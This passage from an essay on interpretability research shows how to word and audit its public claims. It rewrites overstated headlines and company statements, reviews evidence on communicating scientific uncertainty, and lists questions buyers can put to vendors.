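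A published list of assumptions can go out of date as the evidence changes. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, begin with two peer-reviewed papers that reached contradictory conclusions about the same mechanism, and a third that found both partly right. They propose continuous review on a public platform, where researchers would post criticisms, failed replications and follow-up results too small for a paper. The community would turn useful tests into guidelines, and software would trace which evidence each claim depends on. If an assumption turned out to be false, the software would mark the claim as dubious and alert everyone following it, but people who had only read about the claim in an old news story would not be alerted.

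The paper describes an invented medical audit in which the conclusion depends on a detail that no headline would mention. A model labels patients' descriptions as urgent or not, and researchers identify the parts of the model that flag possible heart attacks. Their evidence is that restoring those parts' activations raises the probability of the word "urgent". But that probability could rise from 30% to 38% while the probability of "routine" rises from 45% to 57%, because other words have become less likely. The model would still prefer "routine" by three to two, as before, so the parts would have had no effect on the decision. In the example, the auditors discover this kind of mistake by comparing the two labels' scores, and conclude that nobody should use the study for clinical decisions until the researchers repeat it with a better measure.

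Lan and colleagues' platform has no users yet. They also suggest that software could calculate a score for each claim, for people to weigh. People would be tempted to quote such scores. Cammarata thought a single "cleanliness" score for neurons was unimportant, but his 90% figure was widely quoted anyway. A grade for a whole class of findings can also mislead. *Case Study*, a web page that grades claims about sparse autoencoder features, gives higher scores to strong individual features than to the bulk of a dictionary, so a bank could learn little about its own fraud feature from the grade for the class.

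Researchers can make grading stricter by fixing the standard before they see the results. Casper did this informally in May 2024, when he published ten predictions about Anthropic's next sparse autoencoder paper. In *EIS XIII* he praised the paper's "brilliant experiments" but judged that it had fallen short of his expectations. McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, set four numerical pass marks for an explanation of a tiny language model. The explanation met three, but McCann points out that it could hardly have failed those because of how he had built it. It missed the fourth, which was the only substantive test. Reporting that it "passed three of four tests set in advance" would be accurate but almost uninformative, so a public claim that mentions a test should also mention whether failure was possible.

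### Six facts

These proposals mostly concern what researchers tell one another. A public claim has less room, but a non-expert could judge it much better if it included six facts:

1. which model and which behaviour the researchers studied
2. how many cases they tried, and in how many the method worked
3. whether they changed anything inside the model or only observed it
4. what they still can't explain
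5. who checked the result, and what the checkers could see
6. which decision the result can support

A comparison can supply several of these at once. For example, Shone and Dunlap rank neurons between keyword searches and trained classifiers as detectors of harmful text, so a buyer can tell what the method is good for and when to choose something else.

The fifth fact matters because "independently audited" covers very different amounts of checking. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient* (2024) explains that some auditors can only send a model questions and read its answers, while others can examine its parameters and activations or retrain it. An auditor may also need documents about how the company built and deployed the model. An auditor without access to the activations can't confirm a claim about features. Authorship matters too, so the paper by Tigges and colleagues, who include Cammarata,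 isn't an outside check on Cammarata's essay. The work by Shone and Dunlap is closer to an outside check.

If nobody has checked a result, a public claim about it can include that fact. In July 2024, Anthropic's interpretability team introduced a set of research notes by asking readers to treat them like preliminary experiments a colleague describes at a lab meeting. This label is honest, but it appears at the top of the page, so it will be missing when someone copies a sentence from further down.

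Here is how the bank might fit all six facts into a statement about its loan model:

> We reran 40 denied applications through our loan model with its features for mismatched addresses switched off, and 12 became approvals. We do not know why the model denied the other 28. An outside auditor with full access to the model repeated the test. Staff can use the result to choose denials for a second look, but not to explain a denial that nobody has tested.

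It takes 63 words. "We can see why our model denies loans" takes eight.

### Three sentences rewritten

Leiphone's headline of October 2026 declared, in translation, that AI is not a black box and that 99% of neurons are clearly visible. It credited the claim to Cammarata, which is already better than stating it as fact. But "AI" should be "an image model", and "neurons" should be "neurons in the last layer". "Clearly visible" should be "easy to interpret", since anyone with a copy of a model can see its neurons. "Not a black box" has to go, because a label for each neuron doesn't explain a decision. What remains is:

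> Researcher reports he can interpret nearly every neuron in one layer of an image model

That is 15 words, only three more than a plain English version of the original claim. It loses much more in interest, because most readers use chatbots and have no reason to care about a layer of an image model. An editor could recover some of that interest by reporting a different fact: "Scientist who called AI neurons tangled now thinks he misread them". This version is 11 words, shorter than the original claim, and has a story in it. It contains few of the six facts, but it also claims much less, so readers need fewer of them.

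The second sentence comes from Andreessen Horowitz's *written evidence on Large Language Models*, which told the House of Lords that "recent advancements in the AI sector have resolved this issue", meaning the black box problem. "Recent advancements" needs to name a result. The best-known candidate at the time was Anthropic's work on a one-layer language model, so "the AI sector" shrinks to one company's researchers. "Resolved" becomes "found readable features in". Even that was progress, since according to Cammarata the typical single neuron in the same small model had scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability. An accurate version for late 2023 would have been:

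> Researchers have found readable features in a very small language model, but nobody knows yet whether the method works on commercial ones.

The accurate rewrite has 22 words where the original had ten, and it no longer supports the argument around it. Peers might well have wondered why it was there. The best edit was probably to delete the sentence, since the firm's arguments about competition and academic research didn't depend on it.

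The third is milder. Goodfire's *on optimism for interpretability* describes the field as devoted to "understanding precisely how neural networks process information and why they produce specific outputs". This is a goal, so it isn't false, but a customer could easily read it as a description of what the field can already do. "Precisely" should go first. "Devoted to understanding" can become "try to work out", and the reader then needs some idea of how often the attempt succeeds. The figure from Anthropic's work on attribution graphs would provide one:

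> Interpretability researchers try to work out why neural networks produce specific outputs. In one 2025 study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, they got satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

The accurate claim is 33 words long, compared with 20 for the original. It is arguably more interesting, since "about a quarter" is more surprising than "precisely". But it would put Goodfire at a disadvantage, because the company would be advertising its field with another laboratory's failure rate while a competitor could keep the word "precisely".

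### Does careful wording work?

Careful wording is worth these drawbacks only if readers notice it, and many communicators fear that readers who do will trust them less. No published experiment appears to have tested this with claims about interpretability. Researchers have tested it with health news, official statistics and climate reports, with fairly encouraging results.

Readers miss some distinctions that matter to scientists. In four experiments published in 2017, Rachel Adams and colleagues asked people how strongly various headlines implied that one thing caused another. People rated "makes" and "increases" as most causal, "can make" as weaker, and "might cause", "linked to" and "associated with" as weakest, without consistently separating those last three. A journalist who changes "drove the decision" to "was linked to the decision" has therefore weakened the claim, but many readers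 will still think the feature might be the cause. If researchers only observed a feature, it is safer to write that nobody has tested whether it affects the decision.

Acknowledging the limitations of research can make people trust it more. Jakob Jensen's *Scientific Uncertainty in News Coverage of Cancer Research* (2008) reports an experiment in which 601 people read news stories with or without the limitations of the research. Readers found both the scientists and the journalists more trustworthy when the story included limitations and attributed them to the scientists who did the research. Attributing the same limitations to outside scientists was less effective. This suggests that a company would earn more trust by stating the limits of its own research than by leaving them for critics to point out.

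Numbers seem to be a safer way to express uncertainty than vague words. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues, 2020) describes five experiments with 5,780 people, including one on the BBC News website. Some participants saw a figure with a numerical range, while others saw a verbal statement that the figure was uncertain. People recognised the uncertainty, but their trust in the figure and its source fell only slightly, and mostly when the uncertainty was in words. "About a quarter of the prompts they tried" is therefore probably a better caveat than "the method has limitations".

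People also disagree about what probability words mean. David Budescu and colleagues showed in 2009 that readers of sentences from United Nations climate reports took phrases such as "very likely" and "very unlikely" to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the reports intended. Printing the numbers beside the words brought readers' interpretations closer to the official ones.

But a range can look careful and still be too precise if it covers only some of the uncertainty. Joshi and colleagues conclude that 47 to 54% of claims have elevated wording, depending on how one treats conventional phrases. That range leaves out the disagreement among the language models that graded the claims, whose estimates ran from 34 to 66%.

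The kind of uncertainty also matters. In a 2020 review of such experiments, Abel Gustafson and Ronald Rice found that reports of disagreement among scientists tended to have negative effects, while error ranges and probabilities tended to have positive effects or none. Coverage of Cammarata's essay that quoted his critics may therefore have reduced trust in the field more than coverage that explained how preliminary the language-model audits were. The critics had a point and still belong in the story, but it is more useful to readers if it explains what the disagreement is about, such as labelling neurons versus explaining decisions.

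Most of these experiments measured what people thought, but *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024) also measured what they did. Sunnie Kim and colleagues gave 404 people medical questions and answers from a fictional AI search engine. When the answers began with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with the AI less and were right more often. The impersonal "It's not clear, but" had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant. Even with the first-person wording, people still followed some wrong answers. That wording was also attached to the answer people were judging, whereas a loan officer reads a caveat in a news story days or months before she opens a file.

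### Questions to ask a vendor or a witness

Officials and buyers can ask the following questions without technical training and without waiting for companies to write better public claims. A company that has done the work should be able to answer them without preparation.

**Which research shows this, and on which model?** Andreessen Horowitz's claim to the House of Lords would have failed this test. A buyer should also ask whether the model in the research is the one on sale. For example, a bank may buy loan software from a company that adapted another company's model, and neither company may be able to see everything the other has done.

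A buyer can ask how many cases the vendor tried and who chose them. Ten good examples mean little if the vendor picked them from hundreds. If the vendor reports no failures, dividing three by the number of cases gives a rough upper limit on the failure rate, so a method that worked in all twenty cases could still fail about 15% of the time. The buyer can then test a few cases of her own, including some awkward ones.

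**Did you change something inside the model, or only watch it?** If the vendor switched a feature off, she should ask how often the decision changed. If the vendor turned a feature up, she should ask whether it ever gets that strong on a real form.

When asked what its tool could not explain, a vendor that has kept records will be able to give a number. A vendor that says the tool explains everything has probably not counted the failures.

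An accurate public claim would say who outside the company has checked it, what they could see, and whether the company could have stopped them from publishing. A restricted review can still be useful, but readers should know about the restriction, as they did with Anthropic's power to veto METR's review.

**What could we do with this that we can't do more simply?** The simpler method might be rerunning a form with a higher income, or training an ordinary classifier on the bank's past cases. If the simpler method works as well, the bank doesn't need to pay for interpretability work.

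A buyer can ask the seller what result would make them withdraw the claim. A serious answer might be that switching the feature off on 100 new denials changed fewer than five of them. The buyer can write that number into the contract and run the test before she pays.
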